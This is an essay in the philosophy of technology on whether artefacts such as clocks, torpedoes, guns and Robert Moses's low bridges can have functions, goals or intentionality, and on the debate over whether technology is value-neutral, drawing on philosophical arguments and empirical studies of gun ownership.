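# Whether artefacts can have goals or intentionality, and whether technology is value-neutral

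## Two questions about artefacts and the terms they need

An artefact is an object, such as a hammer, bridge, thermostat or computer program, that people make intentionally, nearly always to serve some purpose. Philosophers have asked two questions about artefacts. The first, which belongs mostly to the philosophy of mind, is whether an artefact can have goals, or states that are about something, as a belief is about the weather. The second, which belongs to ethics and the philosophy of technology, is whether an artefact can carry moral values, or whether good and bad lie only in what people do with it. People imply answers to these questions in everyday speech when they say that a thermostat wants the room warm, that a chatbot is trying to please, or that a gun is only a tool.

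Both questions are older than computers. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), owning a machine is a capital crime because the inhabitants fear that machines will improve until they become a race that replaces humankind. Engineers have more often seen technology as a means to ends that a client or society chooses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, this view is the root of the value-neutrality thesis, the claim that artefacts contain no values and only their uses can be good or bad. Most philosophers of technology reject the thesis, though their reasons differ considerably.

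### What counts as an artefact

On the usual philosophical definition, an artefact is something that somebody made intentionally, by modifying some material, for a purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* traces these three conditions back to Aristotle. Wood shavings are not artefacts because the carver did not mean to make them. A stick thrown for a dog is not an artefact because nobody altered it, and the scraps of a sheet torn up idly are not artefacts because nobody made them for a purpose.

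The boundary between artefacts and other objects is blurry. People wear a path between the kitchen and the vegetable garden without meaning to, and it may look exactly like one laid out on purpose. A stone used as a hammer loses fragments from the first strike and slowly becomes round, but no particular blow turns it into a modified object. The anthropologist Dan Sperber concludes from such cases that "artefact" is useless as a theoretical term. This is a problem for a general theory of artefacts, but it matters little to an inquiry into guns, clocks and thermostats, which count as artefacts wherever the boundary is drawn.

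### Function, and a clock that has stopped

An artefact's function is what it is for. This may differ from what people use it for and from what it happens to do. A clock that stopped years ago is still for telling the time, which is why its owner calls it broken. The owner may use it as an ornament, and it casts a shadow on the wall, but neither changes its function.

In *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, Artiga says a theory of function must distinguish functions from side effects, such as the noise of a laptop fan, and make sense of malfunction. It should also help explain why the thing with the function exists. For artefacts, unlike biological organs, the theory must also explain how the first zip ever made already had a function, and how an amulet against the evil eye has one although no amulet has ever performed it. Philosophers have proposed four sources of function, and the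 stopped clock can test each.

The designer's intention is the most obvious candidate for what gives an artefact its function. According to the philosopher Karen Neander, an artefact has a function if its designer believes or hopes that it will have a certain effect and selects it for that effect. This explains why the clock still has its function when its mainspring wears out, since the maker's intention has not changed. It also covers the zip and the amulet. It does not easily explain functions that nobody intended. A totem pole, for example, may strengthen the identity of a group whose members have never thought of it that way. The sociologist Robert Merton called such functions latent.

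Another possibility is that actual use determines an artefact's function. Someone who drives in a nail with the heel of a shoe gives the heel a function for the occasion, as people often do with objects. But if present use decides the matter, a broken clock kept on the mantelpiece as an ornament is working perfectly, and nothing can count as a malfunction. Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas avoid this result while keeping the link with use. They tie function to a use plan that designers draw up and pass on to users. The plan must rest on good reasons to think that the object's physical make-up will do the job.

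Robert Cummins proposed, originally for biology, that a part's function is the contribution it makes to some capacity of a larger system. The account suits components such as a car battery, which contributes to the car's capacity to carry people. It works poorly for a stopped clock, which contributes nothing to anyone's timekeeping. On this account, the clock has no timekeeping function, so it cannot be failing to perform one.

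Ruth Millikan instead defines a thing's function historically, as the effect for which people (or, in biology, natural selection) kept reproducing its ancestors. Clockmakers went on making clocks because earlier clocks told the time, and a broken clock inherits that function from them. The first zip had no ancestors, so Millikan adds a derived function that comes from the maker's intention, which means her account still relies partly on design.

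The clock example is therefore evidence that present use and causal role are incomplete accounts of function, but it doesn't help us choose between design and history, since both give the right answer. Artiga combines design and history. On this account, in a paradigm case of artefact function, people have reproduced things of that type partly because of an effect, and some agent also designs, produces or intends to use this particular one for that effect. Beth Preston instead accepts two kinds of function, one based on history and one on causal role, but her account cannot cover the amulet.

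This choice matters for the question about minds because some philosophers hope to use a mental state's function to explain how it can be about anything. If every function depended on somebody's intentions, the explanation would be circular, because intentions are themselves about something. Functions that come from natural selection avoid this problem, since natural selection involves no intentions.

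### The dual nature of artefacts

Kroes and Meijers (2002), in *The Dual Nature of Technical Artifacts*, start from two ways in which people ordinarily describe the world, as physical objects in causal interaction and as agents who represent the world and act in it. They claim that an artefact needs both descriptions. A complete physical account of the stopped clock would list its wheels, their masses and the friction between them, but it would not include the word "broken", because calling a thing broken means judging it against what it is for. Intentions alone do not make a clock either, because its function has to be realised in a physical structure that is adequate to it. Inventors have wanted to build perpetual motion machines for centuries, for example, but have never succeeded.

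The amulet never had an adequate structure and the broken clock no longer has one, so a defender of the dual-nature view must either loosen that last requirement or deny that the amulet has a function. Computer programs raise a different problem because they are hard to classify. Kroes and Meijers observe that one can kick technical artefacts but not legal codes or universities, and that programs share features with both groups.

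On this view, the intentional side of an artefact consists of what its designers and users intend and believe. This does not mean that the clock has a mind of its own. The intentional side may also include more than the programme recognises. *The functional bias of the dual nature of technical artefacts program* (2011) criticises the programme's supporters for reducing it to function alone.

The view also bears on values. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, argues that anyone who treats artefacts as mere physical objects will find no values in them, but will also have left out their functions. Kroes, in *Technical Artefacts*, goes further and holds that artefacts have inherent moral significance because of their dual nature. The step from function to morality still needs an argument, because an artefact can be good at something nobody ought to do, as a thumbscrew can be good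 for torture.

### Goals, aboutness and intentions

Behaviour is goal-directed when it tends towards an outcome and adjusts when something gets in the way. Researchers usually look for two signs of this, persistence (the ability to recover after a disturbance) and plasticity (the ability to reach the same outcome from many starting points). Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree with at least two partly independent components, so whether something has a goal may not be a yes-or-no question.

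Intentionality is the property of being about something. The term comes from the Latin *tendere*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* compares the mind to a bow whose arrows can be aimed at different targets. Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874 and held that all mental states have intentionality and that nothing else does. The word is easily confused with "intention", which means a commitment to bring something about.

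A car's fuel gauge, an example from Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, shows the difference between intentionality and intending. The position of the needle is about the amount of petrol in the tank, and it can be wrong, as when it points to "full" while the tank is empty. But the gauge does not intend anything. A driver who reads it may intend to stop at the next filling station, and that intention is also about something, a future stop. Intentions are thus one of many kinds of intentional state, along with beliefs, hopes and fears. Bratman (1987) explains their special role in action by treating them as elements of partial plans. Once the driver has decided to stop, for example, he or she still has to work out where. The question of original and derived intentionality is whether the needle has its aboutness in its own right or only gets it from the people who build and read gauges.

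### Five things one might attribute to an artefact

We can use these terms to sort claims about machines by how much each one commits the speaker to. A homing torpedo, which steers by the sound of a ship, can illustrate all of them.

1. *It serves a purpose.* A navy ordered it for sinking ships. An unguided torpedo has a purpose too.
2. *It pursues an outcome.* When the ship turns, the torpedo turns after it, and it can find the ship from many starting positions.
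3. *It represents that outcome.* Some state inside the torpedo stands for the ship's being hit, which is more than a reaction to louder noise on the left.
4. *It intends the outcome.* The torpedo has a commitment to sinking the ship, of the sort that settles further choices.
5. *It is morally responsible for the outcome.* The families of the drowned sailors could rightly blame the torpedo, and not only the people who fired it.

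It is easy to grant that artefacts can have purposes and pursue goals, and it would be very odd to blame a torpedo. Most of the philosophical argument concerns representation and intention. The list ranks claims by strength, but an object can meet a stronger one without meeting a weaker one. The fuel gauge represents the state of a tank but pursues nothing, and cells in an embryo follow chemical gradients towards their places although nobody made them for a purpose.

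Responsibility comes at the top because standard moral philosophy requires moral agents to be intentional agents, and often to be capable of moral reasoning as well. Some writers reject this requirement. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders defend a "mind-less" moral agency that needs no intentions, and Bruno Latour counts anything that makes a difference to a system as an agent. Christian List (2025) accepts the requirement and argues that some AI systems might one day meet it. He relies on a version of Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that these wider accounts of agency leave open whether AI systems could also bear responsibility.

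### Values, influence and moral agency

Writers who deny that technology is neutral sometimes call it a moral agent. Often they are only making the denial more emphatic, and they conflate the claims that technology is value-laden, that it shapes what people do, and that it is a moral agent.

A speed bump shows the difference between shaping action, being value-laden and having conduct of one's own. It makes drivers slow down, as does a tree that has fallen across the road, so both shape action. But only the bump exists because someone was concerned about safety, and calling it value-laden adds something to the observation that it slows cars. Neither description implies that the bump has conduct of its own for which anyone could praise or blame it.

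Some philosophers argue directly from influence to values. They hold that an artefact is value-laden to the extent that it makes certain goals easier to reach and others harder. The fallen tree is a problem for the simplest form of this argument. Its defenders can reply that a tree has no designer, whereas somebody chose what the bump would make hard. That is a sensible reply, but the argument then depends on design as well as influence. Attributing moral agency to artefacts is a further claim. Peter-Paul Verbeek accepts Latour's view that technology alters human action but rejects full symmetry between human and technological agency. Sven Nyholm treats machines as tools or collaborators under human direction.

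### How the two questions come apart

Designers make seat belts to protect people in a crash, so if design can put values into things, a seat belt is a strong candidate for carrying the value of safety. But a seat belt has no goals. Many belts lock when the strap jerks, which is a kind of adjustment, but if the lock fails, nothing in the belt finds another way to protect the driver.

A chess program is the reverse case. It heads for checkmate from an enormous range of positions and switches to another line of attack when the opponent closes one, so it shows both persistence and plasticity. Yet winning at chess is ordinarily neither morally good nor morally bad. The program might embody its makers' regard for winning or for elegant play, but as Heyndels points out, values can be aesthetic or prudential as well as moral, and the dispute about neutrality concerns moral values.

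Both verdicts can be disputed, perhaps especially the one about the chess program. If they are correct, proving that guns have no aims of their own would not settle whether guns are value-neutral, and proving that a program really pursues an outcome would not settle whether it carries any moral value.

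## Guns and the claim that tools carry no values

Nobody in the neutrality debate thinks that a gun has aims of its own, so guns are a convenient case for asking whether an object can carry values. The American National Rifle Association's slogan, "Guns don't kill people, people kill people", expresses the view that it cannot. *On Guns and other Devices* describes this view as holding that guns are innocent means, equally useful for defending and taking life, and that all that matters is who uses them and for what. The essay contrasts this with the view that a society where guns circulate freely is a different place from one that controls them strictly.

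These two views conflict less directly than they seem to, since a thing might change a society a great deal without containing any values. People who repeat the slogan usually mean that the gun contains no values, that holding it does not change anyone, and that any harm comes from bad users. Philosophers have attacked all three claims, with quite different arguments.

### Pitt's argument

The philosopher Joseph Pitt, who endorsed the gun slogan in 2014, gives the fullest defence of the value-neutrality thesis. In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Boaz Miller reconstructs Pitt's argument in three steps.

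1. If artefacts embody values in more than a trivial sense, it must be possible to identify those values empirically from the artefacts.
2. It is not possible to identify values empirically from artefacts.
3. Therefore artefacts embody no values, or embody them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt defines a value as a person's or group's "endorsement of a preferred state of affairs" that motivates action. On this definition, someone who values clean rivers endorses rivers being clean and is motivated to help make them so. Pitt calls the definition pragmatist because it ties values to what people do.

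Pitt supports the second step with a challenge about the Long Island overpasses that the planner Robert Moses supposedly built low to keep buses, and with them black and poor New Yorkers, away from the beaches. He asks his opponent to point to the value on a blueprint of one overpass. If the opponent points to the arrow that gives the clearance above the road, that is a number, and nobody takes the blueprint's many other numbers, such as the depth of the roadbed, for values. The finished structure consists of bricks, stones and pavement, and Pitt asks what colour its values are and how much they weigh. Moses may well have had racist intentions, but they were states of his mind and not of the road.

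The word "trivial" in the conclusion refers to a 1953 argument by the philosopher Richard Rudner that scientists cannot decide how much evidence is enough without considering how bad it would be to be wrong. Engineers considering a cheaper way to cast a concrete ceiling face the same problem, because they have to weigh money against safety. Pitt accepts that the ceiling reflects this weighing. But every human decision involves something similar, so he thinks calling the ceiling value-laden only repeats that people have values when they make decisions.

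In *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts*, Costa and Andrade (2024) also find what they call the "too many values" argument in Pitt's work. Many people make decisions about an artefact, and each decision involves values, so it would be arbitrary to pick one as *the* value of the artefact. People who use or look at it also bring different values to it. The president of Pitt's university, Virginia Tech, may see its football stadium as a source of prestige, a player as a step towards a professional career, and someone else as contrary to everything a university should stand for. An F-16 fighter jet is a weapon of war, but people also admire the way it manoeuvres.

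### Strong and weak versions of the thesis

Whether an argument refutes the value-neutrality thesis depends on how strongly one reads the thesis. Pitt separates three versions, and Heyndels describes another in which the values in an artefact cancel out.

| Version | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | No artefact could embody a moral value | A single possible artefact that embodies one |
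| Too many values | So many values go into an artefact that naming one tells us nothing | A principled way to pick out the values that matter |
| Agnostic | Nobody knows whether artefacts embody values, because nobody knows what such a value would look like | A reliable method of identifying one |
| Cancelling | Artefacts embody values, but the good and the bad always balance | One artefact in which they do not balance |

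The strong version is the easiest to refute because it is a claim about what is possible. Its critics need only one possible example of a value-laden artefact. An imaginary planner who built low bridges for racist reasons would be enough, provided that the bridges would embody the racism, so historians' doubts about Moses's motives make no difference here.

Pitt says he has put more effort into defending the "too many values" version than the strong one, so a critic who points to one value-laden artefact has not fully answered him. The cancelling version seems to have no serious defender, and Heyndels doubts that adding and subtracting values in this way makes sense. Even if the burglaries a gun prevents did balance the murders it makes possible, there would be no reason to expect the same balance in a thumbscrew.

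### Whether embodied values must be identifiable

Miller rejects Pitt's first premise because a value can be present even if no one can identify it. Pitt's definition of a value might support the premise, since it says that values motivate people, and people presumably have to be able to recognise a value that motivates them. But Miller argues that values need not motivate, since a person can value the beauty of mathematics without wanting to do mathematics. He proposes instead that a value is any basis for ranking some states of affairs above others.

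A further problem with Pitt's definition is that if values are endorsements that motivate, an object without a mind cannot have any, which makes the thesis true by definition. Pitt had said that he did not want to win in this way. Heyndels suggests defining a value as what people endorse, rather than their act of endorsing it. If somebody approves of fairness, for example, their approval is an attitude to the value of fairness. This correction seems right, and it leaves open whether an object could embody fairness or its opposite.

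Miller also offers counterexamples to the first premise. A blind admirer of archery may value excellence in the sport yet be unable to recognise a good archer. Values in technology are also often effective because nobody notices them. An open ban on black visitors to the beaches would have met opposition, whereas a low bridge attracts little attention.

Heyndels does not think these examples work. The blind admirer could learn a good deal from how the archer talks, or from feeling how steadily she draws the bow. More generally, a thing may be identifiable even if most people cannot identify it. A programmer could tell from a social network's code whether it boosts its owner's posts, even though someone who cannot program could not. To refute the premise, Miller would need an example of a value in an artefact that nobody could ever discover, and he does not give one.

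Heyndels has the stronger argument here, but his defence makes the premise much less demanding, since it now requires only that somebody with suitable training and evidence could find the value. Pitt never specifies who must be able to identify the value, and his demand for colours and weights suggests he meant something stricter.

### Whether anyone can identify them

Miller first challenges the second premise with cases in which people have written the values down. The design documents for a computer game that teaches girls to program name autonomy and gender equity as guiding values. A danger sign conveys concern for safety, and its shape and reflective surface matter as well as its words, since a sign that dazzled drivers would not make them safer. Heyndels replies that Pitt can accept all this, because the sign has a message only when people interpret it and the metal itself has no values.

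Miller's more ambitious proposal, the Values-Principle, gives a sufficient condition for an artefact to embody values. An artefact embodies the values of a value-laden function if it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively and those features have no other reasonable justification.

The furnaces of the Nazi death camps, which Miller discusses using work by the philosopher Eric Katz, show how the principle applies. Their function was to dispose of the bodies of murdered people quickly, which was plainly evil. They had more muffles (the chambers that hold the bodies) than an ordinary crematorium furnace, so they worked faster. They also lacked ornament and did not keep different people's ashes apart, because there would be no funeral. There would have been no reason to combine these features in an ordinary crematorium, so by Miller's principle the furnaces embody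 the values of the extermination programme. Miller can also answer Pitt's challenge to point to something by pointing to the extra muffles.

Miller argues that working out the justification for a feature can count as observation even though it involves reasoning, because scientists also reason when they observe. Without any theory, J. J. Thomson's report of discovering the electron would be little more than a description of water drops behaving oddly near charged plates.

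This is a fair reply, but the principle depends heavily on its first condition. It describes how a value passes from a function to an object, and a neutralist may deny that functions have moral values apart from the intentions of the people behind them. The principle also settles little about guns. The barrel, trigger and sights of an ordinary rifle serve hunting and target shooting as well as murder, so there is nearly always another reasonable justification for them. A gun disguised as a pen would be a better candidate for a tool that carries a value, because the disguise has few uses apart from surprising someone.

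Heyndels rejects the second premise for a different reason, namely that Pitt's purely physical description of the bridge leaves out its function and the intentions behind it. Yet researchers regularly discover functions. Biologists have established what hearts are for, historians investigate why an official ordered a particular design, and anthropologists study social functions that members of a community do not recognise. People can morally approve or disapprove of what somebody intended a thing to do. So Heyndels thinks that if historians can establish that builders designed a gas chamber for mass murder and that its operators mainly used it for that, they have empirically identified a moral value in it.

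He also allows that the value an artefact embodies can change. By most accounts, Alfred Nobel did not intend dynamite for killing people, but that use is now part of the reason people still make it. If most uses of an artefact deserve a different moral verdict from its original purpose, it may come to embody a different value.

The argument is more convincing about functions than about values. Archived letters might prove that a planner had a racist purpose, but Pitt grants that planners can have such purposes. Heyndels still has to show that the value belongs to the bridge as well as to the planner, and he accepts that values in artefacts ultimately derive from people.

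But functions also derive from people, and they still belong to artefacts. When a clock stops, we say the clock itself is broken, not only its maker's intention. Pitt would therefore have to deny that artefacts really have functions, or explain why human purposes can give a thing a function but not a value. He can't explain this just by observing that values have no weight or colour, because functions have none either.

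### The sea dike

In the same year that Pitt attacked the idea that artefacts can embody values, Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes defended it. They begin by separating two distinctions that people often confuse. A thing has *final* value if it is good for its own sake, and *instrumental* value if it is good as a means to something else. It has *intrinsic* value if its goodness comes from the thing itself, and *extrinsic* value if it depends on the thing's relation to something else, such as a person or a system of evaluation.

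All four combinations are possible. Wisdom is Miller's example of something intrinsic and final, since it belongs to the wise person and people seek it for its own sake. Holiness is final but extrinsic, because an object that is holy in one religion may be ordinary in another. Fashionableness is extrinsic and instrumental, since it changes with the fashion and people want it in order to be attractive. Education can serve as an example of something intrinsic but instrumental, since it belongs to the educated person but is a means to wisdom.

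According to van de Poel and Kroes, a value that an artefact embodies must be extrinsic and final. The neutralist is right that an artefact would have no value without people, and Miller agrees that a gun floating in outer space is neutral. But this doesn't settle whether, once people are present, the value lies in the artefact itself or only in what they do with it.

Their main example is a sea dike. The function of a knife is to cut, and whatever good or bad comes of the cutting is a separate matter. The function of a dike is to protect people from flooding, which is hard to distinguish from safety, and safety is something people value for its own sake. On their account, an artefact embodies a value if it meets two conditions:

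- its designed properties have the potential to achieve the value or contribute to it, in appropriate circumstances; and
- people designed it for that value.

A dike meant to be safe but built of loose sand would fail the first condition. Van de Poel and Kroes would say that its designers intended safety but that the dike does not embody it. They also distinguish embodied value from the value people realise in use. A sound dike embodies safety even if nobody maintains it and it later fails. The first condition also concerns the artefact's physical make-up. A rare stamp may be valuable, but its rarity does not make it embody value, because rarity is not a physical property.

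An artefact can embody a real value and still be a bad thing to build, all things considered. A dike might protect one village from flooding by sending the water into the next, or it might protect a weapons factory. So even if safety from flooding is not always good, it doesn't follow that the dike is neutral. Promises and medicines can also be good in one respect and bad on the whole.

The dike also helps with the "too many values" argument. One of its builders may have worked for the wages, and a minister may have approved it to win votes. Costa and Andrade answer that such motives explain why people took part, but that the artefact is characterised by its function, not by these motives. The function therefore provides a principled way to select among the many values involved. The value selected this way won't always be moral. The stadium at Virginia Tech is for playing and watching football,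 and perhaps there is no moral value in that. Costa and Andrade suggest that critics of neutrality need not talk about values, because they can condemn an artefact directly for the goal it serves or for how it achieves that goal.

Miller answers the charge of triviality by arguing that embodied values last. The New York subway has many staircases and few lifts. Its builders could have made it accessible to disabled people at the start, but doing so now would mean digging up much of it. In 2016 the United States still controlled its nuclear arsenal with 1970s computers that used eight-inch floppy disks. A decision built into steel or software can outlast both the people who made it and the attitudes behind it. This makes such decisions important, but it is not by itself a reason to say that the artefacts contain values.

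On van de Poel and Kroes's account, whether a gun carries values depends on which gun it is. A target pistol and an army rifle have different functions, and an army may order its rifles for defence or for conquest. A dike or a death-camp furnace is a better counterexample to the strong thesis because its function is less open to dispute.

### Whether a gun changes the person who holds it

Bruno Latour, writing in 1994, rejected both the slogan that people, not guns, kill people and the opposite claim that guns kill people by themselves. In his view, when a person holds a gun, both the person and the gun change. A man who set out only to hurt somebody may form the goal of killing once he is armed. Latour attributes the act to the person and the gun together.

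Peter-Paul Verbeek makes a similar claim in his theory of mediation, which describes how technologies in use shape what people perceive and do. He argues that a gun helps define the situation by offering particular possibilities for action. The person holding it becomes "a potential gunman" and the opponent a potential victim. Verbeek adds that this does not reduce human responsibility.

Miller, who also rejects neutrality, draws on his own experience to object to Verbeek's argument. He carried an M-16 rifle for about three years of compulsory military service in a non-combat role, and it made him feel like someone carrying a heavy broomstick. He contrasts this with the memoir of Geoffrey Canada, who grew up in the South Bronx and carried a gun as a teenager. Canada felt like a superhero and knew he would eventually pull the trigger if he kept carrying it. Miller asks which experience is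 more valid, and how someone who has never held a gun could tell. He thinks arguments from experience may persuade only people who have had the experience, though he doesn't conclude that Verbeek is wrong.

Other testimony supports Canada's. According to the anthropology magazine Sapiens, people in a Haitian community said that young men there "were not the same" after touching a gun, and spoke of the gun almost as an amulet. An essay from Santa Clara University makes the point in terms of habit, arguing that owning a gun does not compel anyone to kill but may gradually incline the owner to act in certain ways.

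Miller's objection is effective against the claim that everyone who picks up a gun *feels* different, but weaker against the claim about possibilities. The young soldier with the "broomstick" could have killed somebody at any moment, and a person he argued with might have been very aware of this. Finding out whether such possibilities change how people behave would require data about many people, not just his memories and Canada's.

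### Bad outcomes without bad people

Morrow (2013), in *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things*, argues against a different kind of neutrality, roughly the thesis that a new technology can have bad effects on balance only if its users have vicious preferences. The precise wording, which the technology-ethics website IEET reproduces, also allows for bad effects when decent users act out of ignorance. This thesis concerns the source of bad effects, not what artefacts contain. Morrow notes that some other arguments against neutrality have a different target.

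Morrow starts from a simple economic model in which people choose among options by weighing their benefits and drawbacks. A technology can change what people do, even if their preferences stay the same, by increasing the benefits or reducing the drawbacks of some options. In particular, it can make not cooperating more attractive, so that decent people who each choose sensibly produce a result that is worse for all of them.

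A made-up example with guns shows how this could happen. Two neighbouring households care only about their own safety. Each feels safest if it alone has a gun, and least safe if only the other has one. The table gives the value of each outcome to one household, where *c* is the cost of buying a gun.

| | Neighbour has no gun | Neighbour has a gun |
|---|---|---|
| Household buys no gun | 6 | 2 |
| Household buys a gun | 8 − *c* | 5 − *c* |

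If a gun costs 4, a household that buys one gets 4 instead of 6 when its neighbour has none, and 1 instead of 2 when its neighbour has one. Neither household buys, so both end up with 6. If a new manufacturing method reduces the cost to 1, a household that buys gets 7 instead of 6 when its neighbour has no gun, and 4 instead of 2 when its neighbour has one. Both households now buy, and both end up with 4. Cheaper guns have made both worse off, though nobody was vicious or ignorant of the facts.

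Morrow also mentions that people tend to give too little weight to the future, so a technology that makes an immediate option easier can lead them to do things they later regret. The numbers in the example are invented, so it shows only that such a case is possible. That is enough to refute the thesis Morrow attacks, which implies that such cases are impossible. How often decent people come to harm in this way is an empirical question.

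### Evidence on suicide and aggression

The best evidence that guns matter regardless of their owners' character comes from research on suicide. In *Handgun Ownership and Suicide in California*, David Studdert and colleagues (2020) followed about 26.3 million adults who had not previously acquired a handgun, linking handgun purchase records to death records from October 2004 to the end of 2016. In that time, 676,425 of these adults acquired at least one handgun, and 17,894 died by suicide, 6,691 of them with a firearm.

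The researchers reported hazard ratios, which compare how quickly an event occurs in two groups. A ratio of 2 means the event occurs at twice the rate in one group as in the other at any given time.

| Owners compared with non-owners of the same sex | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide by any method | 3.34 | 7.16 |
| Suicide by firearm | 7.82 | 35.15 |

Gun owners' overall suicide rate was more than three times as high as that of non-owners among men and seven times as high among women. A defender of the slogan may say that people who are determined to die will find another way if they have no gun, but this does not explain the difference well. If people without guns always substituted another method, owners would die by firearm more often and by other means less often, and their overall suicide rate would be the same as everyone else's.

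A more serious difficulty is that people who are already at risk may be more likely to buy a gun. Some buyers probably were already at risk, since the rate of firearm suicide was highest immediately after the first purchase. But 52 per cent of the firearm suicides among owners happened more than a year after that purchase. If owners were simply a more suicidal group, one might also expect them to have higher rates of suicide by other methods, and they did not. This is not conclusive, because an owner in a crisis would probably use the gun, which would lower the rate of suicide by other methods.

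Evidence from the Israeli army avoids part of this problem, because conscripts do not choose to be issued with a rifle. In 2006 the army reduced soldiers' access to their weapons at weekends. Gad Lubin and colleagues (2010) found that the suicide rate fell by about 40 per cent, mostly because there were fewer firearm suicides at weekends, while the weekday rate did not change significantly. The study compares the years before and after the change without a control group, so something else may have contributed. Still, taken with the Californian results, it suggests that access to a gun itself is likely to raise the risk of suicide, an effect that does not depend on vicious preferences. Suicidal crises often pass, and most people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide.

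The evidence on aggression is weaker. In a 1967 experiment, Leonard Berkowitz and Anthony LePage had students receive electric shocks from a partner and then let them shock him back. Students who had received many shocks gave more back when a rifle and a revolver lay nearby. Arlin Benjamin, Sven Kepes and Brad Bushman (2018) combined 78 independent studies of this "weapons effect", with 7,668 participants. On average, weapons increased aggressive thoughts, hostile interpretations of other people and aggressive behaviour, but did not significantly increase anger. However, some of these averages did not hold up when the researchers checked for publication bias, and they concluded that the published literature tends to overestimate the effect. These findings modestly support Verbeek's claim, but a brief reaction in a laboratory falls far short of Canada's certainty that he would pull the trigger.

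### Whether an effect can amount to a value

A neutralist can accept all these findings. *All Technology is Value-neutral* takes the position that technologies may advance or undermine human values, but only persons hold values. On this view, a gun in the house may raise the risk of suicide without containing a value, just as a fallen tree slows traffic without containing one.

This is correct as a point of logic. An artefact can have a large effect without embodying a corresponding value. Asbestos insulation caused cancer long before the people who installed it understood the danger, but it did not embody a wish to harm anyone. An artefact can also embody a value without yet having had the corresponding effect. On van de Poel and Kroes's account, a sound dike embodies safety even if no storm ever tests it.

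The reply leaves the slogan unable to support most of what people use it for. If guns raise the risk of death among people who are neither wicked nor ignorant, dealing with bad users is not enough, and there is a reason to consider waiting periods, storage rules or limits on access. These measures have drawbacks too, and we can't work out from the hazard ratios how to weigh them. But nobody can dismiss the measures merely because the gun itself is neutral.

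Miller thinks there is also a practical difference between calling a device evil and expecting people to use it for evil. Suppose officials consider building death-camp furnaces in case of some future catastrophe. Miller argues that if the furnaces are neutral, the officials must weigh possible good uses against bad ones, so they have less reason to refuse than if the furnaces were evil in themselves. This seems doubtful, because a neutralist who expects monstrous uses has all the reason they need to refuse.

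Pitt suspects that people call artefacts value-laden to shift blame from themselves to machines. Miller answers that arms dealers use neutrality for the same purpose when they say they only supply tools. He also cites Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, who admitted exploiting technicians' belief that their work was morally neutral. Costa and Andrade add that no court would accept "the machine gun made me do it" as a defence. A designer, a seller and a user can all be responsible for the same death, so the fact that people can use either view as a bad excuse does not favour either side.

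The Californian figures are strong evidence that handguns are dangerous to their owners, but not that handguns embody a disregard for life. On van de Poel and Kroes's account, handguns would embody that disregard only if somebody had designed them with that aim, and most manufacturers presumably did not. A trigger lock, by contrast, embodies safety in the same way as the dike does, because its designers made it to prevent deaths and it can prevent them.

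## Robert Moses's low bridges and the politics of structures

Most gun makers presumably did not set out to disregard life, so a structure whose designer had bad intentions gives critics of neutrality a stronger example. They usually choose the low road bridges that Robert Moses built over his parkways on Long Island, east of New York City. Moses shaped the region's roads, parks and bridges for about half a century from the 1920s. Philosophers have often retold the story of these bridges, but historians still disagree about whether it is true.

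### Winner's account

The political theorist Langdon Winner made the story famous with an essay first published in 1980. Winner (1986), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, counts about two hundred low overpasses on Long Island, some with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Buses were twelve feet tall and could not pass under them. This kept poor and black people, who normally travelled by bus, off the parkways to Jones Beach, Moses's celebrated public park, while white people with cars could drive there. Moses also vetoed a plan to extend the Long Island Railroad to the beach.

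Winner took his account of the motive from *The Power Broker* (1974), Robert Caro's biography of Moses, which attributes the low bridges to class bias and racial prejudice. Winner adds that such structures keep shaping a city long after their builder has died. The motorists on the parkways were simply driving, so someone who asks only whether people use a bridge well or badly will miss this influence.

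Winner uses "politics" to mean arrangements of power and authority among people, and what people do within those arrangements. He thinks an artefact can be political in two ways. Its design may settle a dispute in a community, as the bridges supposedly settled who would use the parkways, or the technology may require or favour a particular kind of authority.

### Designs that settle a dispute

Machines installed at a Chicago factory also had a hidden purpose. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II spent an estimated $500,000 on pneumatic moulding machines for his reaper works. According to the historian Robert Ozanne, whom Winner follows, McCormick wanted to "weed out the bad element among the men", meaning the skilled workers who had organised a union. Unskilled workers could run the machines, but the castings were worse and cost more. The company abandoned the machines after three years, by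 which time the union was gone.

A design can have political effects that nobody planned. Winner points out that buses, pavements and buildings long shut disabled people out of public life, mostly because designers had neglected their needs. His main example of an unplanned effect is the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. The machine cuts the plants and shakes off the fruit, so breeders produced tougher, less tasty tomatoes that could survive it. The harvester reduced costs by about five to seven dollars a ton, but each one cost more than $50,000 and suited only very large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, although total production rose. By the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs.

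William Friedland and Amy Barton, who studied the controversy, concluded that the machine's developers had no wish to concentrate the industry. Winner blames a longer history in which publicly funded farm research favoured large agricultural businesses, and he calls the harvester an embodiment of that social order. The figures do not justify the word "embodiment", because they are only evidence of a large effect, which a neutralist can accept. Winner is more convincing when he argues that people had choices about the machine, such as whether to adopt it and whether to add electronic sorters, and that they should examine such choices as carefully as new laws. This advice would be good even if the harvester embodied no values.

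### Technologies that need a kind of authority

A higher bridge or a cheaper harvester might have had different social results. Winner asks whether some technologies would have the same social results however they were designed. In 1872 Friedrich Engels argued against the anarchists that a cotton mill would need strict discipline even if its workers owned it, because the steam engine fixes the timing of everyone's work. Winner's plainest example is the atom bomb, which any state, democratic or not, has to keep under a rigid chain of command.

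Claims of this kind vary in strength. Engels thought that the mill *required* authority, whereas many supporters of solar energy claimed only that it *suits* democracy, because local communities can run small installations themselves. The claims also vary in scope. A mill's discipline might apply only inside the factory, and Engels treated its implications for the rest of society as a separate question.

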